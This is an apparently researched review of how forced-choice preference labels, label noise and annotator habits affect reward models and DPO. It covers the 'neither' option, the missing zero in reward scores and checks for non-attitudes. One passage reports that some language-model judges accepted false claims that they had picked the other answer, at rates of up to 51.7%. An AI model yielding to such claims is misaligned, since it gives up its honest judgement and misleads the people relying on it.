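The most important difference is the quality of the options. The headsets were all worth having, both kidney patients had a claim to treatment, and Dhar chose products that students would find attractive. These studies are therefore most informative about annotators who see two good answers, or two answers with conflicting merits. They are much less informative about an annotator who has to choose between "Sydney" and "Melbourne" as the capital of Australia, because she wants neither answer and may know why both are wrong.

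How often people put off a choice also depends on how important it feels and how much time they have. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2015) found in seven experiments that people put off important decisions more often than unimportant ones, even when waiting cost money and brought no material benefit. This didn't happen when one option was clearly better. *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* (Dhar and Nowlis, 1999) found that people in a hurry put off difficult choices less often. Rating a chatbot's answer usually feels less important than allocating a kidney, and annotators often work quickly. Both findings suggest that annotators with a "neither" button may not use it every time they have doubts, so a low count of "neither" votes wouldn't prove that the remaining picks were firm preferences.

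Practice is unlikely to help annotators as much as it helped the headset participants, who saw the same five products repeatedly and could form a ranking. An annotator usually gets a new prompt and two new answers each time. She may develop a general sense of what makes an answer good, but she can't learn which of the two answers she prefers by seeing them in 20 other combinations.

Undecided people may use a small difference to decide, and this is probably the result that carries over best to comparisons of chatbot answers. In the kidney study, the difference could be one drink a week. With chatbot answers, it might be length, layout or a slightly friendlier opening. HelpSteer2-Preference had an explicit rule of this kind, which favoured the shorter response. Without such a rule, annotators could still settle on a common habit. If some prefer the longer answer and others the shorter one,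 their picks partly cancel out over many pairs. If they all prefer the longer one, the data will look like strong evidence that length matters to them.

The consumer research suggests another possible bias, towards answers that are unremarkable in every respect. An annotator who can't decide between a brilliant answer with a flaw and a dull but adequate one might choose the dull one because it is easier to defend. This is only a conjecture, since Dhar and Simonson studied products. A compromise option also needs an extreme on each side, so the conjecture would fit the InstructGPT rankings of four to nine answers better than a single pair.

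Some of the judges are now language models, as in the legal dataset of Franzone and colleagues, and giving them an option not to choose may not be enough. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave kidney dilemmas from the earlier human studies to models from 2024 and 2025. On 14 forced choices, people picked the less popular patient 17% of the time, while eight models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. When offered a coin flip or a similar option, the models rarely used it, even where many people did. Training on a small set of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, but the cases where they did so still didn't match people's.

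## What does a reward model learn when neither answer is good?

Suppose 73 of 100 annotators pick "Sydney" over "Melbourne" as the capital of Australia, and 73 of another 100 pick a good explanation of why the sky is blue over one that is nearly as good. A reward model that fits both results puts the same one-point gap between the answers in each pair, and the picks contain no information that both cities are wrong answers.

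### Scores without a zero

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to both changes neither the predicted picks nor the loss. For example, adding −4 turns scores of 2 and 1 into −2 and −3. More comparisons of the two answers would give a more precise estimate of the gap but would never determine the constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves this in a general form, in which every prompt can have its own constant. A score of 1.5 on a question about capitals may therefore mean something different from 1.5 on a request for a poem.

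A trained reward model still outputs a number for every answer. That number depends partly on the network's starting values and partly on what the model learned from other prompts, and it may well be lower for bad answers than for good ones. Comparisons with better answers also help: if some annotators compare "Canberra" with "Sydney", the model can learn to score "Sydney" far below "Canberra". But these comparisons don't show how good an answer has to be before people accept it.

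The missing zero does no harm for some purposes. Sun and colleagues point out that a developer who only wants to find the best answers just needs scores that rank them correctly. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty doesn't need the zero either, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies the weight of each answer by the same factor. The zero matters when a system has to decide whether its best answer is good enough to show, or when a developer wants to know which prompts the language model handles badly.

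Medical data show that an annotator's pick may reveal little about how good the chosen answer is. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares preference votes on medical answers with clinicians' safety ratings of the same answers. In 46.0% of 5,162 votes, the chosen answer was rated no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one. In 19.8% of the clinical votes, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria. Many of these pairs may have contained two equally safe answers, but a reward model trained only on the votes can't distinguish them from pairs of equally dangerous ones.

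### A value for rejection

A "neither" button can supply the missing zero. Rho and Lee treat rejection as an outside option whose value is the acceptance threshold for the prompt. In their model, an annotator values each answer and the outside option with some random error, and picks whichever comes out highest. They assume that the errors follow a skewed bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, and they count scores from the acceptance threshold. The chances of the three votes are then

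P(A) = exp(a) / (1 + exp(a) + exp(b)),

P(B) = exp(b) / (1 + exp(a) + exp(b)),

P(neither) = 1 / (1 + exp(a) + exp(b)).

The 1 is exp(0), because rejection has a score of 0. This is a logit model with three options, and it gives very different predictions for the two sets of scores that had identical predictions under the Bradley–Terry model.

| Vote | Scores of 2 and 1 | Scores of −2 and −3 |
|---|---|---|
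| First answer | 66.5% | 11.4% |
| Second answer | 24.5% | 4.2% |
| Neither | 9.0% | 84.4% |

A forced choice yields only one number per pair, the share of annotators who pick the first answer, and one number can't determine two scores. The extra button gives three shares that add up to 100%. Two of them can vary independently, which is enough to determine both scores. Each answer's score is the logarithm of the share of people who choose it divided by the share who reject both. The first answer in the table scores log(66.5/9.0) = 2 in one case and log(11.4/84.4) = −2 in the other. A positive score means the answer is above the threshold for its prompt.

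### When the button makes no difference

Leaving out the button removes the zero, but it may leave the gap between the two answers intact. *Decision Conflict, Choice Deferral and Power Logit* (2020) sets out the logit model with and without an outside option. The two agree if people never choose the outside option, which corresponds to replacing the 1 in the formulas above with 0. They also agree on the odds between the two answers when people do choose it. To see why, take only the annotators who picked an answer and divide P(A) by P(A) + P(B). The long denominator cancels, which leaves

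exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula. In both columns of the table, 73% of those who pick an answer pick the first one. If people behave like this model, a forced choice gives the right gap, and so does a free choice after the developer deletes the "neither" votes. Forcing has an advantage for the bad pair because it gives the developer 100 picks to learn from rather than about 16.

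The proof depends on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that adding a third option doesn't change the odds between the first two. The logit model makes this assumption, but it failed in the kidney study. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to that study's choices would give the more popular patient a reward 2.06 higher than the other patient's when the coin-flip option was offered, and 1.62 higher when it wasn't.

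The assumption can fail for a group even if it holds for each member. Imagine that 40 of 100 annotators don't know the capital of Australia, and prefer a confident answer naming Sydney to a hesitant one naming Melbourne by 36 to 4. The other 60 know that both are wrong and would reject both if they could. If forced to choose, they pick the hesitant answer by 45 to 15 because it is less misleading. The confident answer wins by 36 to 4 when there is a "neither" button, a gap of 2.20, but only by 51 to 49 when there isn't one, a gap of 0.04.

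In this example the forced picks give the better training signal. Deleting the "neither" votes would remove everyone who knew the answer and train the reward model only on the votes of people who didn't. If the 60 had picked by length instead, the forced picks might have been worse. A difference between free and forced odds therefore indicates bias relative to one of the two questions, but deciding which question the developer should have asked requires a separate argument.

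Mixed groups cause another problem that more data can't fix. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues about preferences that depend on something the reward model can't observe, such as what each annotator knows. If developers draw the pairs uniformly, the fitted scores rank answers by their average chance of winning, not by their average value to people. Suppose 60 annotators slightly prefer a precise but wrong drug dose to a useless remark, while 40 choose the remark because they realise the dose could kill. The dangerous answer wins by 60 to 40 and gets the higher score. With a "neither" button, many of the 40, and perhaps some of the 60, could have rejected both.

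### Does the assumption hold for texts?

A direct test would show the same pairs of chatbot answers to two groups of people, give only one group a "neither" button, and compare the two groups' odds of picking one answer over the other. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

The closest study of chatbot answers, *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024), uses simulated people. It starts from the observation that almost any text has near-copies. Suppose people are equally likely to choose "dog" or "cat" as their favourite pet. Adding "feline" should split the cat lovers' votes and leave "dog" at 50%. The logit model instead gives each word a third of the votes, so "dog" drops to 33%. Xu and colleagues conclude that human preferences between texts violate the model's assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

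They then trained reward models on answers to a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also stood in for the annotators, and was told to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. It chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, however many it was shown. A reward model trained on 800 pairs, with one answer from each model, picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. One trained on 800 sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers did so in less than half.

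Three similar answers split 70% of the picks, about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%. A logit model scores the most-picked answer highest, so it favoured the kind of answer that most simulated annotators didn't want.

This experiment shows what a wrong assumption can do to a reward model, but it doesn't show how people choose between texts. Training on ordinary pairs also worked well. The experiment provides little evidence about the gap between two answers when annotators have a "neither" button, because rejection isn't a near-copy of either answer. Near-copies could, however, distort the zero. The logit model predicts that half of annotators will reject an answer with a score of 0 when it appears alone, but only a third will reject both answers when it appears next to a near-copy with the same score. But someone who rejects "Sydney" is unlikely to accept "It is Sydney".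 Rho and Lee call the assumption a tolerable approximation for a fixed prompt with an explicit outside option, and add that tasks with correlated answers would need a richer model.

More evidence is available on people's choices outside chatbot annotation. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) lists near-duplicates, similar options and clearly inferior "decoys" among the additions that change how people divide their choices between other options. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) tests the assumption by comparing the logit model with a more flexible model that includes it as a special case. The test strongly rejected the assumption on two datasets about trips to work and to the shops. On artificial data that satisfied the assumption, the test wrongly rejected it slightly less than 5% of the time, as expected.

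The closest human evidence for texts comes from search results. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) describes an experiment by Eickhoff in which online workers judged a relevant document alongside two irrelevant ones, one distinctly worse than the other. The workers tended to rate the better irrelevant document as more relevant than they otherwise would. A bad chatbot answer might likewise look acceptable next to a terrible one. But Eickhoff's workers rated documents in groups of three and had no option to decline, so we can't use the result to estimate how much a "neither" button would change the odds between two answers.

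### Guesses and habits

So far the example with the two capitals has assumed that people have a reason for their forced picks. If they guess, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that 90% of people with a real preference favour answer A, but that 30% of annotators want neither answer and flip a mental coin. The share of picks for A is then

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%.

The gap in scores falls from log(90/10) = 2.20 to log(78/22) = 1.27, but A still has the higher score. With enough data, random guessing alone won't change which answer scores higher unless everyone guesses.

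Guessing shrinks large score gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. With the same 30% of coin flips, a 60% preference becomes 57%, and its gap falls from 0.41 to 0.28. That is a loss of about 30%, compared with 42% for the stronger preference. Annotators also guess more on some pairs than on others, so a developer can't correct the scores by multiplying them all by one number. A 78% preference could just as well come from a pair on which nobody guessed and 22% of annotators sincerely preferred B.

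Smaller score gaps make reinforcement learning favor the better answer less strongly. When β is 1, a gap of 2.20 multiplies the odds of generating A rather than B by 9, while a gap of 1.27 multiplies them by only 3.5. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so smaller gaps alone don't change which answer it selects. But reward models usually learn from one pick per pair, and guesses make the order harder to learn. In 100 picks, guesses reduce the better answer's expected lead from 80 to 56.

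Reluctant annotators distort the reward gap more when they share a habit than when they guess. Suppose 90% of annotators with a real preference still favor A, but all the reluctant ones pick the longer answer. A then gets 93% of the picks and a gap of 2.59 if it is longer, but 63% and a gap of 0.53 if it is shorter. Real preferences are the same in both cases, so the two-point difference comes entirely from length. If more than 44% of annotators were reluctant, A would lose when it was the shorter answer, even with 90% support among the rest. If that support were only 60%, one reluctant annotator in six would be enough to cancel A's lead.

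Collecting more picks makes the reward model's estimates more precise but does not reduce this error. Because every answer has a length, a reward model that learns to score by length from pairs of bad answers can also do so for pairs of good ones.

The calculations are certain, but the evidence that people form such habits when they want neither answer is indirect. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's website for comparing language models, warns that longer, more confident or more conversational answers may win votes even when the information is about equally good, and that some users may go by length, tone or formatting instead of reading both answers carefully. These are possible explanations for votes, but they don't show how people vote when they want neither answer.

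There is better evidence that weak preferences are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer again in 73.9% of comparisons where they had first called it "much better", but in only 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly better". Twenty-nine comparisons are too few to rule out pure chance. These people also had an "about the same" button, so some of their least certain judgements may not have been recorded as preferences.

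### Choices that changed without notice

We might expect an annotator with a firm preference to notice when someone attributes the opposite choice to her. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 people recruited through the website Prolific. Each person compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dialogue data and picked the better one. The next page sometimes showed the chosen answer and asked for a reason. Four times per person, it instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that presented it as their choice.

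People explicitly objected in 18 of these 200 cases. The other 91% of swaps went undetected, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four. One participant had picked an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When the page showed the rival answer instead, which calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The reasons people gave for the swapped answers suggest that some had kept track of their original choices. The reason drew on the swapped answer in 21% of cases, matched the original choice in 34.5%, and was too vague to match either in 35.5%. By Wu's broader count, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. Some may have suspected a mistake and carried on because they had nothing to gain by objecting.

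The page also showed only one answer, without its letter, so participants couldn't look back at the other. A person can have good reasons for a choice and still forget which of two unfamiliar texts they chose. The experiment supports the idea that many picks are weakly held, but it didn't measure how many people wanted neither answer, because it had no "neither" button and didn't compare free with forced choice. Participants' picks matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which also suggests that many of these pairs were close or hard to judge.

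Wu found a related weakness in language models that act as judges. Wu had 15 models each pick an answer and explain why, then calmly told them they had picked the other one. Nine models accepted this false statement no more than 1.5% of the time. When Wu asked for a choice without an explanation, four models became significantly more likely to accept it. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Replacing human annotators with models therefore doesn't guarantee firmer preferences.

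### How many bad labels does it take?

In a separate experiment, Wu trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (two billion), on 160,800 pairs from the same Anthropic data after randomly swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some of them. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers on a clean test set halved when 16.3% of the training labels were wrong for DeBERTa, and when 32.6% were wrong for Gemma.

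An annotator who picks by coin flip gives the wrong label half the time, so swapping 16.3% of the labels has the same effect on average as replacing 32.6% of them with coin flips. This is close to the 30% in the calculation above. For Gemma, the equivalent is 65%.

A reward model should be less confident when its labels are less reliable, so a smaller gap isn't in itself a failure. When 16.3% of labels are swapped, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a gap of 2.20 will fall to 1.21 even in a perfectly trained model. Most of the drop in DeBERTa's gap could therefore be the correct response to noise. Gemma's gaps shrank more slowly than this calculation predicts, which may mean that the larger model was less affected by the noise or that it stayed too confident.

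The result is worrying because the usual test of a reward model barely detects the problem. That test measures pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one.

| Labels swapped at random | Fall in pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged over the range in which the gap halves. That is fair when 10% of labels are swapped but rather generous at 30%, where accuracy has fallen by 4.5 points. The clean model is only about 17 points above chance, the level accuracy reaches when 50% of labels are swapped, so the fall covers about a quarter of that distance. Still, a developer with no clean model for comparison would have little reason to notice. At 30%, the reward model also ranked about a fifth of the test pairs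 differently from the clean model, far more than you would expect from the fall in accuracy.

Wu also reversed the labels on particular pairs. Reversing the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. We would expect annotators to be reluctant to choose in close pairs, so this suggests that errors on them matter a great deal. But reluctant annotators wouldn't normally get every close pair wrong, so the experiment resembles a strong shared habit more than guessing.

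Randomly swapping labels left the reward model with a preference for longer answers, even though the swaps themselves didn't favour them. The linear correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped. At 50% it fell back to 0.15, but the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, reached 0.39. As the labels became less informative, the model apparently relied more on length, which is easy to learn.

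Finally, Wu used DeBERTa reward models for best-of-N selection on 200 prompts with up to 64 answers each, and judged the selected answers with the clean reward model. With clean labels, selection improved the average score by 0.335. With half the labels swapped, selection was effectively no better than picking an answer at random. We should expect this, because swapping half the labels is equivalent to replacing every label with a coin flip.

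The corrupted reward models nevertheless gave increasingly high scores to the selected answers as N grew. This too follows from the method, since the highest of 64 scores is usually larger than the highest of two, even if the scores are unrelated to quality. It does show that rising reward scores are not evidence of better answers. Wu used a clean reward model instead of people to judge the answers and didn't run reinforcement learning, so the effect on a finished chatbot remains an inference. Wu also estimates that the original labels already contained 10–15% noise before the swaps added more.

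### When DPO learns from a bad winner

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on comparisons, so a bad answer that wins one changes the model's own probabilities. Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital with "Canberra" 50% of the time, "Sydney" 30% and "Melbourne" 20%. Annotators compare only the two wrong answers, and 73% pick Sydney. With β at 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the odds of Sydney over Melbourne have risen from 1.5 to about 4.1, a factor of about 2.7.

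The model could reach those odds by keeping Canberra at 50% and moving Sydney to 40% and Melbourne to 10%, or by reducing Canberra to 5% and raising Sydney to 76% and Melbourne to 19%. The loss is the same either way. This is another form of the missing zero, since the comparisons determine the odds between the two wrong answers but not how often the model should give either.

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that if a good answer can't appear in the comparisons, the DPO update gives the model no signal to make it more likely. They state that its probability doesn't change at all, but this can hold only approximately for a real language model, because its answers share parameters and their probabilities must add up to one. Training on comparisons between Sydney and Melbourne may therefore make Canberra more or less likely as a side effect,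 but the comparisons don't determine which.

Another of their theorems describes the language model that DPO produces in the ideal case, if chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently. An answer gains probability according to how much more often it appears among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. The formula doesn't include the answer's absolute quality. In the special case where the rejected answers come from the starting model and β is 1, DPO produces a model that imitates the chosen answers, even if they are bad.

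In experiments by Pan and colleagues, performance changed little when they varied the quality of the rejected answers and kept the chosen ones fixed. It improved consistently when they kept the rejected answers fixed and used better chosen ones. Better chosen answers also helped when the quality gap between the two answers stayed the same, so the benefit didn't come only from a wider gap.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, recommend pairs in which both answers are good. They started with an eight-billion-parameter language model, collected answers from 17 models, and had other language models score them from 0 to 9. Choosing pairs with high scores, a moderate gap of two or three points, and a mix of the model's own answers and those of other models raised the average benchmark result by 2.46 points. Because that gain comes from the whole combination, it doesn't show how much the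 high scores contributed. The scores also came from language models rather than people, and prompts that produce two poor answers may differ in other ways from those that produce two good ones.

Some developers respond by discarding pairs whose preferred answer is bad. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO is especially sensitive to the chosen answer and removes pairs during training if that answer is low quality. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) applies a similar rule to safety, dropping a pair unless the preferred answer meets an absolute safety threshold, so that the model doesn't learn to produce "less harmful" content merely because the alternative was worse. Both filters need a separate measure of quality or risk because the preference label doesn't provide one.

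The concern about harmful pairs is plausible, but the experiments by Pan and colleagues and by He and colleagues measured general quality, not this case. Suppose both answers give instructions for making a poison, and the annotator picks the vaguer one. A reward model can usefully learn from that choice that less detail is better, and might then score a refusal even higher. DPO makes the vague instructions more likely relative to the detailed ones. If the comparisons include no refusals, training on them doesn't directly make refusals more likely.

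## How can forced labels that carry no preference be found?

A label alone doesn't show whether the annotator had a preference, so finding the labels that carry none takes further evidence, such as a second answer from the same person, answers from other people, or the time the annotator took to choose. Survey researchers have faced this problem since the 1960s. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) compared the answers that the same Americans gave to political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, a person's answer in one interview poorly predicted their answer in the next. Converse argued that many people had no opinion on these issues and answered anyway. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes.

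His simplest model divides people into those with a fixed opinion and those who guess, so anyone who changes sides must be guessing. Guessers also give the same answer again half the time by chance, so there are about twice as many guessers as people who changed sides. Critics replied that people may hold real opinions that a survey measures badly, which would also make their answers unstable.

### Four kinds of response

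Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to human feedback. They sort annotators' responses into four kinds and recommend how to handle each. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies on a 100-point scale and sometimes rated the same exchange more than once.

| Kind of response | Example, with one person's ratings | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
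| Non-attitude: no preference exists | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms it on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the person misreads the task or the scale | A reply that merely repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
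| Genuine preference, though perhaps not a settled one | A reply that agrees with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 | Train on it |

To tell real preferences from forced picks that reflect none, a developer can show an annotator the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, or swap the order of two answers. They can also compare the annotator's responses to different items that involve the same value. A real preference should stay consistent across all these checks. For forced picks, the simplest score is the share of repeated pairs on which the annotator picks the same answer both times. Guessing gives a score of about 50%.

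Ghafouri and colleagues ran the repetition check on PRISM and the rewording check on another dataset, PluriHarms. They defined the order check but didn't run it. Both datasets contain ratings of single items, not forced choices, and unstable ratings don't always mean unstable choices. Someone who rates two answers 60 and 40 on Monday, then 80 and 60 on Friday, has raised both ratings by 20 points but would still pick the first answer.

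Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which a person gave the same reply from the same model two scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine preference. These numbers cover only ratings that changed, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of whether anybody could have a preference about the exchange. They thought nobody could have one about greetings and similar small talk, so they counted all 18 changes on those exchanges as non-attitudes. But a person's rating of "Hi there!" might have depended on the replies she had just seen.

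The paper gives two very different rates of inconsistency for PRISM. In the main analysis, 136 of 683 pairs of similar exchanges were inconsistent (19.9%). In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 were inconsistent (54.9%). The robustness check apparently drew on a wider pool, but the gap is so large that neither figure is a reliable estimate.

### Repeating a forced pick

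The October 2026 study *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is closer to forced choice because participants compared two answers to a query they had once sent to ChatGPT themselves. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer both times in 51 of them (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% for "much better" picks and 58.6% for "slightly better" ones, but this gap could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.17 on a simple test).

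Under Converse's model, the 24 changed picks would imply about 48 guesses, almost two-thirds of the total. But the same result could occur if nobody guessed and everyone leaned towards one answer strongly enough to pick it 80% of the time. The chance of the same pick twice would then be 0.8² + 0.2², which is also 68%. Even a third round wouldn't settle the matter, because under both explanations people would make the same pick all three times in 52% of comparisons. (Some of the changes may also have been moves to the "about the same" button, which neither calculation allows for.)

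Which explanation is right matters for training, because a guess contains no information about the answers, but an 80% lean is a preference that enough data would reveal. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a lean of 75% can be defensible. The repeat study was stricter and kept only the "much better" picks for its reward model, 291 of 673. A steady lean of 71% would produce a repeat rate of 58.6%, so the dropped picks may have contained useful information.

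Checking whether annotators repeat their picks is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 project. But 20 repeats are too few to identify guessers reliably. If a developer excluded everyone who matched fewer than 14 of 20 earlier picks, about 6% of pure guessers would pass, and nearly half of the annotators who truly repeat their picks 68% of the time would fail. Repetition also reveals little about any single label, since annotators see most pairs only once.

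### Changing the words

For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues selected seven pairs of similar requests and judged three to be the same request in different words. When annotators rated both versions, their two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 24% of cases for the reactor pair but only 5% for a pair of harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs. Few annotators would know what the technical terms in the reactor requests imply, so they may have relied on how alarming the wording sounded.

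In each of the other four pairs, the researchers thought one request was more harmful. Annotators rated the milder request as more harmful by more than 15 points in 7.9% of 392 cases, which is hard to explain except by carelessness or an unusual view. In 106 cases, they rated the worse request as more harmful by more than 15 points. The paper counts every gap of at least 15 points as an inconsistency, which gives PluriHarms an overall rate of 35.7% (240 of 673 cases). So 44% of those inconsistencies are distinctions that the researchers themselves considered correct.

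This shows how much the rewording check depends on the person who decides which versions are equivalent, who in this study was a single researcher. The check also takes more work than repetition, because somebody has to write the alternative versions and make sure they don't add or remove anything.

### Scoring the annotators

According to the paper's abstract, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. These figures come from a separate measure that uses neither repeated nor reworded items. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models assign the PluriHarms requests to themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator and each theme with at least five requests, they then calculated

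inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of random samples of her ratings.

A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do overall. A lower ratio means that she rates requests on the same theme more alike. The researchers averaged each annotator's ratios and split the annotators at the median.

The half with lower ratios gave harm ratings that averaged 13.19 points higher than the other half's. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

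Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and called a request harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the result for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The published 18.6% roughly matches the sum of the two, 28 of 150, so it appears to overstate the effect of filtering. Some results would also change if the annotators were divided at random, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests. A comparison with random halves would show how much of the 11.3% is due to consistency.

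The larger problem is that a careful annotator can have a high ratio. Li and colleagues generated requests on each theme that ranged from benign to clearly harmful, so ratings within a theme should vary. Imagine two annotators who each rate ten requests about self-harm, from mild to severe, and ten harmless questions about business. The strict one gives 90 to all ten self-harm requests, while the lenient one gives 90 to the five worst and 10 to the rest. Both give 10 to the business questions, and both would give the same ratings if they did the task again.

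The strict annotator's ratio for self-harm is 0, and the lenient one's is about 1.4. The lenient annotator's average rating is 20 points lower. Ghafouri and colleagues found the same pattern in PluriHarms, where annotators with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65). They interpret this as a sign that unstable judgements are biased towards permissiveness. The example shows that the pattern can arise without any instability, though it doesn't prove that this happened in PluriHarms. Unless someone compares the ratio with actual repeat ratings, a filter based on it may remove lenient annotators rather than careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

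### Timing the pick

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, and recording the time takes almost no effort. Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of evidence. The total starts at zero and drifts towards the better option, with random changes along the way. The person picks an option as soon as the total reaches a fixed distance on that option's side. This happens quickly when one option is much better, but usually takes longer when the two are equal, because only the random changes move the total.

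Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version of this model. If r is the difference in value between A and B, and the total has to travel a distance of 1, then

P(A picked) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2r)),

average decision time = tanh(r) / r, or 1 if r is 0.

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a different scale. The second adds the information about time.

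| Difference in value | Chance of picking the better answer | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

If a pick for A counts as 1 and a pick for B as −1, the average pick divided by the average time equals r. Sawarni and colleagues built a training loss on this relation and designed it so that small errors in the estimated times hardly affect the scores. In tests on two kinds of artificial data and a dataset of about 500,000 generated images, it produced more accurate scores than training on picks alone. In the simplest test, the error from training on picks alone grew rapidly with the size of the rewards.

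The table shows why decision time helps most when the difference between answers is large. People pick the better answer almost every time whether the difference is 2 or 4, but they take about twice as long when it is 2. Time is much less useful when the difference is small. Going from no preference to a difference of 0.5 shortens the average decision by only 8%, while the times of individual decisions between equal options have a standard deviation of about 0.8. So even if the model is right, the time of a single pick isn't enough to show that the annotator had no preference.

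All the decision times in these experiments were simulated with the same model that the method assumes. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used real ones from MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements per pair from a pool of 227 crowdworkers. It trained reward models to put larger score gaps between answers when the preference seemed stronger. Response time was a poor sign of preference strength, even though the study compared times only within the same annotator and among texts of similar length. Using the annotators' own statements that a preference was clear or slight improved the result on a standard benchmark by 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators improved it by 3.0 points.

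Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times in MultiPref were hard to interpret because annotators also had to state how strong their preferences were, judge separate qualities and give reasons. A dataset with a simpler task might give better results. But annotators can also answer quickly because they haven't read the answers, or slowly because they read carefully before reaching a firm view.

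### Filtering by disagreement

Agreement between annotators has long been a common filter. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues took votes on a scale from −3 to 3, averaged the three closest votes on each pair, and excluded the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, if the votes are −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is excluded. This rule excluded 10% of pairs, and another 22% were excluded because their average rounded to zero.

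Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements most. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw votes, 0.843 after the filter for spread, and 0.878 after they excluded the zeros. They conclude that the final data are reliable.

Much of this rise is automatic, because filtering out disagreement raises agreement. If three annotators chose among the six possible votes by rolling a die, their kappa before filtering would be zero. Of the 216 possible results, 60 satisfy the rule on spread, and 54 of those also have an average that doesn't round to zero. Among these 54, kappa is about 0.8, although nobody had a preference. The raw votes in HelpSteer2-Preference already agreed moderately well, and the two filters removed about three pairs in ten, whereas they would remove three-quarters of random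 ones. Both facts are better evidence of the dataset's quality than the rise in kappa. Wang and colleagues also kept the three closest votes in HelpSteer3-Preference.

Filtering by disagreement can't remove a bias that annotators share. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have produced the second response more often, or that people may favour what they read last. Showing some pairs in both orders would help distinguish these explanations.

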